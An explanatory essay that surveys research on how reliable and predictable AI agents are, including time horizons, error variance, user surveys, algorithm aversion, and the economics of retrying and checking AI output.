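The 50% horizons have grown quickly. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, though the 95% confidence interval is 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's latest update, from November 2026, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent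 models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

METR's headline horizons are for 50% success, which is far from dependable, and its 80% horizons are always much shorter. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, since the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. A commenter on *metr time horizons now 10x year*, an online discussion, thought that these two trends had begun to diverge in early 2026. That would mean the length of tasks agents can complete half the time was growing faster than the length they can complete more dependably, but with intervals as wide as Opus 4.6's, the divergence could also be noise.

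Task length is an imperfect guide to success. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changes across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, so a user should expect about the same chance of success on a 5-minute task as on a 25-minute one. Results also differ widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

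Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined how this mixture of systematic and random failure changes as tasks lengthen. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error has two parts: bias, which is how far its typical answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its answers scatter around the typical one. One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge, programming and safety, generally collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance.

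Longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short answers to the same question. In the longer half, a much larger share of the error was random, but accuracy was about the same. Difficulty therefore can't fully explain the link between longer reasoning and randomness. It is still possible that models reason for longer once their reasoning has gone wrong.

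Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were less random than those of smaller models on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. Here, "more random" means that variance makes up a larger share of the error, which can happen even when the answers scatter less. For example, if bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, the random share doubles from 25% to 50%.

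Averaging reduces random errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. Averaging works for exam questions, but it can't correct an action an agent has already taken, such as issuing a refund.

### Whether average performance and predictability conflict

If a task can only succeed or fail, an agent's accuracy determines how much its results vary. With accuracy p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 at 50% accuracy, 0.4 at 80% and 0.1 at 99%. Above 50%, results vary less as accuracy rises, so accuracy and predictability don't conflict. The variance comes partly from chance differences between runs of the same question and partly from differences between questions, and the proportions can differ even between agents with the same accuracy. On GAIA, after correcting for the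 small number of runs, chance differences between runs account for about half of GPT-5.5's variance and about 30% of the most accurate agent's.

Average performance and spread can conflict only when results come in degrees, such as minutes saved or damage done. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two agents that each manage files with 80% accuracy. One sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder, and the other sometimes deletes it permanently. A pass-or-fail benchmark would rate them equally, and it would also miss the 40 minutes that the bookkeeper loses in a bad week with her first agent. There is little evidence on severity, but it follows the same pattern as the evidence on accuracy. On τ-bench, the most capable model from each company also broke the fewest rules.

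Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that reliability needs no separate measures because sufficiently capable models will also be reliable. They accept that a perfect agent would be perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers keep designing harder tests. The tracker's data give the objection some support. Accuracy and overall reliability correlate at 0.92 across the 15 agents, although the link between calibration and accuracy accounts for part of this. Accuracy and outcome consistency correlate at 0.43, or 0.66 without the least accurate agent, which is consistent mainly because it nearly always fails.

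A buyer has to trade accuracy against outcome consistency only when choosing among agents that no other agent beats on both. There are two such agents, the most accurate one and the most consistent one. They differ by one percentage point of accuracy and 0.02 of consistency. For comparison, a single τ-bench task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy on that benchmark. Each of the other 13 agents is both less accurate and less consistent than one of these two, so a buyer who values consistency has no reason to accept its lower accuracy.

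On GAIA, however, more accurate agents do not tend to discriminate better. The most accurate agent gets 79.2% of questions right, but its discrimination score of 0.57 is the lowest of all 15. Another agent gets 68.5% right and has a discrimination score of 0.80. A user who checks doubtful results might reasonably give up 11 points of accuracy for much better warnings of likely errors, but those warnings would not help a user who never checks.

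Developers can also face a trade-off between average performance and predictability within a single system. A higher temperature may help an agent find better solutions but make its runs less alike. Rabanser and colleagues note that training for consistency could discourage the exploration a model needs to discover new strategies. Extra computing can ease the trade-off, since averaging many answers reduces both error and spread, but a developer with a fixed budget must still choose between, for example, 32 answers from a small model and one from a larger model.

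## How people value predictable AI

In a survey of more than 80,000 users of one chatbot, unreliability was the most common worry about AI. But when researchers ask people to choose between forecasting programs, many prefer the one whose results vary more. These findings conflict partly because users apply the word "unreliable" to frequent mistakes, large mistakes and mistakes they can't predict.

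### Complaints about unreliability

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot Claude to tell an AI interviewer about their hopes and fears for AI, and 80,508 people in 159 countries did so. Claude then sorted their answers into categories. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 26.7% raised unreliability, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). The unreliability category covers invented facts, fake citations, other inaccuracies and the work of checking for them.

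Anthropic also counted how many people mentioned each of five benefits of AI and a competing harm. Decision-making was the only pair in which more people mentioned the harm than the benefit. While 22% said AI helped them make better decisions, 37% said its unreliability got in the way, and 79% of those people had experienced the problem themselves. Nearly half of all lawyers had experienced it, though lawyers were also the most likely to say that AI had improved their decisions.

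Some of these complaints are about not being able to predict when an AI will be wrong. One American respondent described an assistant that sounds sure but is often wrong as a permanent "fact-check tax". Suppose a lawyer receives 20 citations, one of which is false. If she could tell which one was doubtful, she would check only that one, but otherwise she has to check all 20. If the assistant made half as many mistakes, she would still have to check all 20, unless mistakes became so rare that she was willing to stop.

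The ranking depends on who answers and how the researchers ask. The respondents were active Claude users, so the survey missed anyone who had given up on AI because of its mistakes. In a separate survey, Anthropic gave Americans a list of 20 possible harms. Job loss worried 64% of respondents, followed by becoming unable to think without AI (56%) and misinformation (52%). Even among the Claude users, concern about jobs and the economy best predicted a person's overall attitude to AI.

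*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But people meant different things by truthfulness: some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the model to voice unpopular views. Two people independently coded the same answers and agreed only moderately on which values the answers expressed.

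People can make complaints and wishes like these without giving anything up. None of the three surveys asked respondents how much average performance they would trade for fewer surprises.

### Bidding for a tool that makes mistakes

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 American adults watch an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid real money for the chance to use it on new diagrams, and earned 50 cents for each success. The bidding procedure was designed to make honest bids the best strategy.

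The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five, a drop of about 3 cents for every two extra errors. A risk-neutral user who expected the tool to keep the success rate it showed in the demonstration would lower her bid by 10 cents, because a tool that works nine times in ten earns an average of 45 cents a task, while one that works seven times in ten earns 35 and one that works half the time earns 25.

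They may have had good reasons. Ten examples are a small sample, and somebody else had written the instructions in the demonstration. Participants had to write their own for the new diagrams, so they could reasonably doubt that they would match the demonstration's smooth runs.

These bids measure the value of accuracy, not of low spread, because the success rate of a pass-or-fail task determines both the average payment and its standard deviation. The standard deviation is 15, 23 and 25 cents at the three success rates. No single reliability ratio fits all three bids, because to arrive at them participants would have had to subtract 1.2 standard deviations from the average payment after one error, 0.48 after three and 0.16 after five.

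The experiment also tested forecastability indirectly. Half the participants saw the tool fail on the simplest diagrams, and the other half saw it fail on the most complex ones. Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy tasks to make the tool seem harder to predict, which would lead risk-averse participants to bid less. The average bids were 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

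Easy errors lowered participants' expectations of AI slightly more than hard errors did. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid significantly less after five easy errors than after five hard ones.

The test is indirect because a tool that fails on simple diagrams is no harder to forecast than one that fails on complex diagrams, once the user has noticed the pattern. Anthis and colleagues similarly distinguish between whether a tool's failures match what users expect and how clearly users can see where it fails. A calculator is nothing like a person, but users know what it can do. To test forecastability directly, researchers could compare a tool whose errors follow a visible pattern with one that makes the same number of errors at random. Anthis and colleagues propose a similar experiment.

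Even then, the average bid could hide the value of forecastability. If a tool works on half of all tasks, a risk-neutral user who can't tell which half will bid 25 cents every time. A user who knows exactly when it will work will bid close to 50 cents on those tasks and nothing on the others, so her average bid is also about 25 cents. Her advantage would show up in how much her bids vary from task to task and in her earnings, which are higher because she never pays for a failure.

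### A preference for variable forecasts

Research on "algorithm aversion" seems to support the idea that people want machines, above all, to be steady. In five studies, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster who did worse, even if they had seen it outperform the human. People lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake.

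A later explanation has nothing to do with steadiness. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, ran nine studies with 4,820 participants and concluded that people have diminishing sensitivity to error. The first unit of error bothers them more than the second, the second more than the third, and so on. One way to write this is

penalty = (size of error)^α, with α between 0 and 1

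Suppose one forecaster is always off by 1, and another is equally likely to be exactly right or off by 2. Both have an average error of 1. With α = 0.5, the steady forecaster's average penalty is 1 and the variable one's is 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71, so the variable forecaster is better. With α = 2, as in the many statistical models that minimise squared error, the average penalties are 1 and 2, so the steady forecaster is better.

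Dietvorst and Bharti found that people prefer methods with more variable performance, all else being equal. In one experiment, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where they worked, participants paid more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of a perfect forecast than to models with the same average performance and expected earnings. People also became less willing to use the best possible algorithm as the task became more uncertain. Perfect forecasts of uncertain quantities are rare, but participants thought their own guesses were more likely to be perfect than the algorithm's, even when they accepted that the algorithm was more accurate on average.

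*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) tested the idea in 16 further studies. In one, participants saw the last 63 departure times of a flight from Chicago and predicted the next. The average was about 6:18, the median 6:13 and the most common time 6:10. The most popular answer was 6:10, with 41% of participants within half a minute of it. Someone who minded every minute of error equally would have said 6:13. In the two studies that included a short numeracy test, people who scored higher were more likely to predict the most common outcome, so confusion is an unlikely explanation.

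Dietvorst also asked people how happy they would be with errors of different sizes when predicting how many of a flower's five petals would have spots. Their ratings fell by 2.3 points on a nine-point scale when a prediction was off by one instead of exactly right. Each further unit of error lowered the ratings by at most 0.95 points.

Dietvorst then tested participants' preferences with real money, offering bonuses of around a dollar or less. Each experiment had about 500 participants. In the first three, they watched two models make nine or ten predictions each, then chose between them. In the fourth, they chose between a model and their own predictions, and he varied which model they saw.

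| Errors of the model that is sometimes exact | Errors of the other model | Average error | Average bonus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 eight times, 9 once | 1 eight times, 8 once | 1.0 against 1.8 | Equal | 87% chose the first |
| 0 six times, then 3, 7 and 11 | Between 1 and 7 | 2.3 against 3.2 | $1.01 against $1.07 | 87% chose the first |
| 0 twice, 4 four times, 8 four times | Always 1 | 4.8 against 1.0 | Equal | 8% chose the first |
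| 0 or 2, equally often | Always 1 | 1.0 against 1.0 | Equal | 51% used the first, 36% the second |

In each of the first three experiments, most participants chose the model with the smaller average error. Someone who minded every unit of error equally would have done the same, so these choices alone don't establish diminishing sensitivity to error. The first two results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that people will accept large errors for a chance of being exactly right. The third experiment does limit how strong diminishing sensitivity could be, because hardly anyone accepted frequent large errors in return for two perfect predictions out of ten.

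The fourth experiment is a much cleaner test of spread because the two models had the same average error and average bonus. Allowing the model's errors to vary raised the share of people who used it by 15 percentage points. When Dietvorst let other participants choose directly between two such models, they again preferred the variable one. But in the main experiment, almost half of those offered the variable model still relied on their own predictions, even though these had been off by an average of about 1.8.

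Travellers can have this preference too, because the fixed penalty for being late at all also makes the first minute of error matter most. A commuter who was certain to arrive one minute late might well prefer a road that was equally likely to make her punctual or two minutes late, because it would halve her chance of incurring the penalty. Usually, though, she can leave earlier, and then more variation in travel time mostly adds to her risk of being late. The users of Dietvorst's steady model couldn't compensate in this way, because it was wrong every time and they couldn't adjust it.

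Dietvorst's results therefore apply mainly to forecasts and advice, where a near miss may be worth little more than a bad miss. A bad prediction cost his participants less than a coffee and did no other damage. He didn't test choices that risk more serious losses, such as using an agent that occasionally deletes files.

### Predictable partners and controllable ones

People are also more willing to accept an imperfect algorithm if they have some control over it. In the three studies in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, participants could use an algorithm's forecasts or make their own. They were considerably more likely to use the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even when the researchers severely limited the changes. Users can usually foresee the behaviour of a system they control, which makes it hard to study the effect of predictability separately from that of control.

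McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, partly separated the two. They had 116 people play a cooking game with an AI partner, preparing and delivering soup for a bonus on each dish. The partner had settings that encouraged or discouraged two jobs, putting onions in the pot and delivering dishes. In some rounds players chose the settings, in others they could only see them, and in the rest the settings were hidden.

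Players rated their partner after each round on a 21-step scale. After adjusting for the score, visible settings raised ratings of predictability by 1.8 points compared with hidden settings, but had no clear effect on how enjoyable or effective the partner seemed. Settings that players could choose raised ratings of predictability by a similar 2.1 points, enjoyment by 1.4 and effectiveness by 1.6. Players also enjoyed working with a partner more when they thought it had followed its settings.

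Players' choice of settings is some evidence that they gave up points for predictability. McDonald and Gonzalez reasoned that a partner encouraged to do one job and discouraged from doing the other is easier to predict than one that might do either. In three of the five kitchens, players favoured this combination even though other settings scored as well or better.

The evidence is suggestive at best. Where another setting scored equally well, players did not lower their score by choosing the one they preferred. Players may also have wanted a clear division of labour, or they may not have known which settings scored best, since they had played only three rounds with control in each kitchen. McDonald and Gonzalez did not estimate how many dishes a player would give up for a more predictable partner.

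A second game shows that people can prefer a lower-scoring partner for reasons unrelated to predictability. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, paired people with AI agents to catch moving targets for points. One of the five agents ignored its human partner and maximised its own score. Teams that included this agent had the highest average score when targets were scarce, yet players chose it in only 20% of pairings in that condition and 23% when targets were plentiful.

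Players rated their understanding of all five agents' intentions similarly, so their ratings don't suggest they found this agent erratic. Their choices depended more on fairness. They preferred agents whose scores were close to their own, and when targets were scarce they disliked agents that took targets they were already chasing. Mayer and colleagues do cite earlier research in which people preferred partners with fixed rules to ones that learned, partly because the rule-based partners were predictable.

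### Feeling able to predict a system

Users may also misjudge how predictable a system is. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a six-item questionnaire to measure how well people feel they can predict a system. It asks whether they agree with statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give."

As preparation, the researchers asked 20 online workers what it meant to feel able to predict an AI system. Some workers associated a little unpredictability with a better or more powerful system. One wrote that AI needs to be "just unpredictable enough" to be worth having, and gave opponents in a racing game as an example. Another expected some future AI to become conscious and therefore slightly unpredictable.

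A handful of comments isn't enough to establish how common this view is, but Dietvorst has suggested something similar. He told Chicago Booth that people might think a machine-learning algorithm is more likely to make near-perfect forecasts than an unchanging one with the same record, because they know it can improve. Someone who reasons this way treats variation as a sign of potential. That makes much more sense for a game, where surprise can be part of the fun, than for payroll.

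Schuff and colleagues then tested the questionnaire on 200 people who used a simple program to classify restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Each participant studied 20 examples, predicted how the program would classify new reviews, and rated its predictability. For some participants, the researchers added random noise to the program's calculations. Those participants made worse predictions but didn't rate the program as less predictable. Only 25 people saw each noisy version, so the study could have missed a small drop in the ratings. Across all 200 participants, the correlation between how predictable people found the program and how well they predicted it was just 0.05.

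When the program highlighted the important words in a review, participants found it more predictable than when it showed the same information in a bar chart, but they were no better at predicting its answers. Participants who trusted the program more tended to predict its answers less accurately.

Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants relied on their own reading of each review and mistook it for knowledge of the program. In an earlier test with coloured shapes and meaningless categories, where people had no opinion of their own, their ratings did vary with how predictable the system was. Most tasks people give AI are more like the reviews. A user with firm ideas about what makes a good answer may overestimate how well she can foresee the system's failures. A developer who relied on her ratings might improve them just by changing a chart.

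### What the choices imply for a reliability ratio

None of these studies estimates a reliability ratio for AI. To do so, researchers would have to vary average performance and spread separately and observe how much average performance people give up for a change in spread. Anthis and colleagues changed both at once. Dietvorst's fourth experiment changed only the spread, so it indicates whether people prefer more or less spread, but not how much average performance they would give up to get it.

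His second experiment comes closest, because participants had to accept a lower average bonus to get the model that was more often exact. That model's bonus averaged $1.01 with a standard deviation of 39 cents, while the other's averaged $1.07 with a standard deviation of 14 cents. The other model was better on both counts, so anyone who valued a steady bonus at all should have chosen it. For the 87% who didn't, the ratio for money would have to be below −0.25, meaning they would accept a lower average bonus to make it less predictable.

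The interpretation changes if participants cared about the size of the errors and paid little attention to the bonus. The model they preferred had an average error of 2.3 with a standard deviation of 3.8, while the other had an average error of 3.2 with a standard deviation of 1.8. Anyone with a ratio below about 0.45 would then make the same choice as most participants, including people who moderately dislike spread. The experiment doesn't show whether participants were thinking about the errors or the bonus.

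Both limits are well below the ratio of 0.8 that Scotland recommends for road schemes. A developer who applied that figure to forecasting errors would have picked the steadier of the two models, which only 13% of participants wanted.

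## When a user gains from less variable AI

Whether a user should want steadier results depends mostly on what she can do about a bad one. The bookkeeper's first agent saves her 60 minutes in four weeks out of five and adds 40 minutes of work in the fifth, while her second saves about 36 minutes every week. If she has to accept whatever the agent produces and only her time is affected, she should choose the first, which saves an average of 40 minutes a week.

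Suppose a bad week also makes her miss a filing deadline, which does as much harm as losing another hour. The first agent's average saving then falls to 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 100 = 28 minutes, so the steadier agent is better. The steadier agent is better whenever the extra harm is equivalent to losing more than 20 minutes.

If she can catch the mistake before it does any damage and do the accounts herself, she neither saves nor loses time in a bad week. The first agent then saves her an average of 48 minutes, minus the time she spends checking, so she should choose it as long as the check takes less than 12 minutes.

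All three cases follow from the shape of a graph of a result's value to her against the result itself. Spread makes no difference if the graph is a straight line. It hurts her if the graph bends downwards, as when losses grow faster than errors, and helps her if it bends upwards, as when she can throw bad results away.

### Retrying a task and repeating it

Two hypothetical agents each solve 70% of tasks. Agent X has an independent 0.7 probability of solving any task on each try. Agent Y always solves the same 70% of tasks and always fails on the others.

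| What the user needs | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A success on the only try | 70% | 70% |
| One success within three tries, with a perfect check | 97.3% | 70% |
| Three successes in three runs of one task | 34.3% | 70% |
| A success on each of three different tasks, one try each | 34.3% | 34.3% |
| The same, with a perfect check and up to three tries each | 92.1% | 34.3% |

The second and third rows are the pass@k and pass^k scores from agent testing, with k = 3. The last two rows assume that Y's weak spots are scattered at random. A chain in which every step must succeed therefore favours Y only if the steps are so alike that an agent that can do one can do them all. Otherwise, both agents are equally likely to complete the chain, because they have the same 30% failure rate.

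*Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) discusses automation in connection with economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, in which one failed step ruins the whole product. Making one step more reliable therefore raises the value of improving the others. In a three-step chain, raising one step's success rate from 70% to 90% adds about 10 percentage points to the chain's success rate if the other two steps are each at 70%, and about 16 if they are each at 90%.

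For a one-off task, Y is never better than X, since X's first try is just as likely to succeed and the user can decide whether to try again. Y can be better when a task recurs. Suppose a weekly report saves the user 60 minutes when it is right, and she can always write it herself. With Y, she checks the first report and then knows whether to trust the rest. There is a 70% chance that Y can do the report, so she expects to save 42 minutes a week. With X, she has to check every week. If she allows up to three tries, she saves an average of 58.4 minutes a week, before subtracting the time spent on an average of 1.39 checks. X is better only if a check takes less than about 12 minutes.

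No real agent is as consistent as Y, so one good report proves little. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that a user would need to check 352 drafts without finding a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.85%.

The benefit of retrying also depends on failed tries doing no harm. If each failure deletes a client's file, allowing up to three tries with X instead of one gives 27 more successes per 100 tasks, but also 12 more deletions. The extra tries aren't worth making if the harm from a deletion is more than 2.3 times the benefit of a success, and in that case even the first try isn't worth making with either agent.

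Rehearsing a task on copies of the files would make Y safe to use, because if the rehearsal works, the real run will too. With X, the real run still has a 30% chance of failing after a successful rehearsal. The user can avoid that risk if they can keep the rehearsed result and skip the real run. Consistency is therefore valuable for tasks like sending emails or moving money, where a rehearsal can't replace the real run.

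### What checking costs

Checking professional work can take hours. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents an OpenAI benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations that take experts an average of seven hours. In one workflow it analyses, a person reviews the AI's output, asks for another if it is unsatisfactory, and does the task by hand after a set number of failures. OpenAI's announcement had said that AI could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but Lijo calculates that review time alone limits GPT-5's speed-up to 3.6 times, which means nearly two hours of review for a seven-hour task.

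Suppose each review takes two hours and doing the task by hand takes seven. With one try, the user spends an average of 4.1 hours per task with either agent. If she allows up to three tries, her average falls to 3.0 hours with X but rises to 5.3 with Y, because she keeps reviewing attempts that had no chance of being right.

A user who doesn't know which kind of agent she has can learn from its failures. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to have X or Y. After one failure, the next try has a 35% chance of success and would save seven hours if it succeeded, so she can expect to save about 2.5 hours by spending two on review. After a second failure, Y is much more likely and the chance of success falls to 16%, so she should do the task herself. Most real agents are a mixture of the two. The GPT-5 agent in Fithian's data had mixed results on only about a third of tasks of similar length,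 and retrying could help only on those.

All of this depends on being able to recognise a good result. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports giving a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, many tries at mathematics problems. With 100 tries per problem, the model produced the right answer at least once on 82.9% of them, and with 10,000 tries, on 98.44%. But when automatic methods had to choose the final answer, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%, because the methods often failed to pick the right answer even when the model had produced it.

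A poor check also limits how much an agent like X can gain. If the check passes every right answer and half of the wrong ones, 82% of the answers it passes are right, however many tries the user allows. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) finds that with imperfect checks the best number of tries is finite and low. For mathematical proofs, by contrast, a program that accepts only valid proofs lets the user keep retrying as long as her budget allows.

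Lijo also models how long a user should spend looking for mistakes. In the model, a draft contains a mistake with probability q. If there is one, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance that it stays hidden shrinks exponentially as she looks. Repairing it takes R minutes, while missing it costs c minutes later. She should stop when another minute of checking saves less than a minute of expected trouble, which gives

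best checking time = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

She shouldn't check at all if the agent's error rate is below q†, which is 0.85% when κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600. With these values, she should spend 18 minutes checking a draft from an agent that makes mistakes in 30% of drafts, and 6 minutes if the rate is 3%. In both cases, 0.85% of her finished drafts still contain a mistake. A better agent saves her time, but it doesn't make her work more accurate until its error rate falls below 0.85%. The exact formula depends on the exponential assumption, and the result about accuracy is only approximate if she stops checking at the first mistake she finds.

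In this model, a user who trusts the agent too much loses time. If the agent makes mistakes in 30% of drafts and she believes the rate is 3%, she spends about 12 minutes less on each draft but loses 33 minutes overall once the extra mistakes are discovered. Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer that checked briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When the reviewer was told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The experiment used one AI model with explicit costs, so it is weak evidence of how people would behave.

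Failed drafts are usually still of some use, but this may not matter much. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) also models a worker who decides how carefully to check AI output. Reducing the effort of redoing failed work by a fifth left the model's results almost unchanged.

A user can sometimes save time by checking less often. If every check takes the same time and running X takes none, she can get a three-step chain right with an average of 2.9 checks by checking only the final result and rerunning the whole chain when it is wrong. Checking after every step takes an average of 4.3. For a ten-step chain, checking only the final result takes 35 checks on average, while checking every step takes 14. Which steps she should hand over also depends on the steps around them. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show that a firm may do best to give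 AI a step that people do better if that step is part of a longer run of steps done by AI.

As agents take on longer tasks, checking their work is likely to become more expensive relative to automating it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling quickly, while slow feedback and scarce experts push up the cost of verifying it. It predicts that this will create pressure to use AI without checking. Users would then lose the cheap checks that make a more variable AI with higher average performance attractive, which strengthens the case for consistency.

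### Forecasts in place of low spread

A user who can't fix a bad result afterwards may still avoid it if she has enough warning. The commuter's infallible app let her do this. It cut the cost of Route A from 74.0 to 60 but that of Route B only from 70.8 to 68, so she switched to Route A.

A fairly poor forecast could also make her switch. Suppose that travel times and forecast errors both follow normal distributions, and that forecasts have the same correlation r with actual travel times on both routes. The uncertainty that remains after a forecast is √(1 − r²) times the original standard deviation, so the costs become

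Route A = 60 + 14.0 × √(1 − r²)

Route B = 68 + 2.8 × √(1 − r²)

The two routes are equally good when r is 0.70, so a forecast that accounts for more than about half of the variance in travel times makes the faster, more variable route the better choice.

But variation can still leave people worse off even when they foresee it. Engelson and Fosgerau (2019) prove in *The value of travel time information* that a forecast never makes a traveller worse off on average. They also prove that even a perfect forecast removes the whole cost of variation only if a minute at home is worth the same to her whenever she might leave. If leaving very early is especially unpleasant, an unusually slow day harms her more than an unusually fast day helps her. Using preferences estimated in Stockholm, they find that 27% of the cost remains with perfect information, or 21% for people with fixed working hours.

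Transport operators can make delays rarer or announce them sooner. *Modelling and evaluating travel information during disruptions* (2025), a study of Swedish railways, treats passenger information as an alternative or a complement to measures such as better maintenance. It finds that information is worth more where delays are larger or less predictable. Operators can also add slack to the timetable, which makes arrivals more predictable but journeys longer.

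An AI agent that warns when it is likely to fail offers users the same alternative. For the bookkeeper who loses the equivalent of 100 minutes in a bad week, the first agent is worth 28 minutes a week without warnings, less than the steady agent's 36. It would be worth 48 if it always warned her in time to do the accounts herself.

With imperfect warnings, the value depends on how many failures they catch and how often they are false alarms:

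value = 48 × (1 − share of successes flagged) − 20 × (1 − share of failures flagged)

Warnings that catch 70% of failures and wrongly flag 10% of successes bring the value to 37.2 minutes, just enough to beat the steady agent. If they catch only half of the failures, the value drops to 33.2 minutes. False alarms matter a lot because successes are four times as common as failures, and each false alarm loses her an hour's saving.

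Some agents that score well on average don't give warnings this good. If confidence followed bell curves of equal width for successes and failures, an agent with a discrimination score of 0.80, like the one tested on GAIA, would let the bookkeeper catch 44% of failures while also flagging 9% of successes. The agent would be worth 32.5 minutes to her. It gives its confidence ratings after the task, so they would help only if she still had time to do the accounts herself.

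Warnings can also reduce the time spent on checks. In Lijo's example, a user should spend 12.3 minutes checking each draft from an agent with a 10% error rate. If a signal divided the drafts into halves with error rates of 0.5% and 19.5%, she could skip checking the safer half and spend 15.7 minutes on each draft in the other, an average of 7.8 minutes per draft. Slightly fewer mistakes would also get through, although the agent would be no more accurate.

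### Uneven reliability and different stakes

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains why users with different stakes may want different systems. "Jagged" means that a system does well on one task and badly on another that looks similar. In the model, tasks lie along a line. The AI knows the right answer at scattered points and has to estimate between them. Right answers drift at random along the line, so the estimate is worst halfway between two known points. For a task at distance a from one and b from the other, the average squared error is

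error variance = a × b / (a + b)

and the user's payoff from relying on the AI is

payoff = 1 − (error variance / q)

Here q is the user's tolerance for error, which is high if mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. She gets 0 if she doesn't use the AI. The variance measures how far off the answer to a particular question is likely to be, not how much answers differ between repeated runs. If she asks the same question again, she gets the same answer, as with Agent Y.

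Gans illustrates the model with a bridge that has one span of 2 metres and one of 8. The average span is 5 metres, but someone at a random point on the bridge is on the long span 80% of the time, so the span she experiences averages 6.8 metres. Similarly, a benchmark that gives each area of work equal weight can make a system look safer than it is for its users. With gaps of 2 and 8 between known points and q = 1, the average payoff on such a benchmark is 0.17 per task. A user whose tasks are spread evenly along the line would average −0.13, so she would be better off not using the AI if she can't tell good tasks from bad.

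If she could see the error variance of each task, she would use the AI on 43% of them and average 0.24 across all tasks. Gans concludes that a check that reveals this is worth up to the difference between informed and blind use, which is 0.38 here. That is right for a worker whose employer insists on AI, but the check is worth at most 0.24 to someone free to do without it.

To represent high stakes, Gans subtracts a further term, φ × (error variance / q)², so that large errors do disproportionate harm. An example with φ = 1 compares two hypothetical systems. The uneven system has an error variance of 0.2 on 90% of tasks and 4 on the rest, an average of 0.58. The even system has an error variance of 0.8 on every task.

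| Tolerance for error (q) | Uneven system, used blindly | Even system | Uneven system, with visible reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −1.22 | −0.44 | 0.68 |

Users with a tolerance above about 4.5 do best with the uneven system, which has the lower average error. Those with a tolerance between 1.3 and 4.5 do best with the even system, despite its higher average error. Below 1.3, neither system is worth using without knowing which tasks it handles badly. If users can see which tasks the uneven system handles badly, it is at least as good as the even one at all three levels of tolerance in the table. A cautious user can therefore benefit from either a more even system or better warnings from an uneven one, and in this example the warnings help more.

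Users can also pay for extra reasoning, which Gans treats as a second, independent estimate that the system combines with its own. If that estimate has an error variance of 1, the uneven system's variance falls from 4 to 0.8 on the hard tasks but only from 0.2 to 0.17 on the easy ones. Users who know which tasks are hard can pay for reasoning only on those.

How users sort between the systems depends heavily on the extra loss term. Without it, all users who blindly use AI prefer the system with the lower average error variance, whatever their stakes. The term is plausible when a mistake creates legal liability or spreads through later work, but less so for casual forecasts, where Dietvorst found that the first unit of error bothers people most.

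The claim that users meet a system's weak spots more often than benchmarks suggest is also less general than it seems from the bridge example, because it assumes that tasks fall evenly along the line. If 80% of a user's tasks fell on the short span, the span she experienced would average only 3.2 metres. In a later version of the paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) says that losses in use exceed those on the benchmark "exactly when" an organisation's most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst. Developers have good reason to improve the most common tasks first, so many users may have smaller losses in use than on the benchmark.

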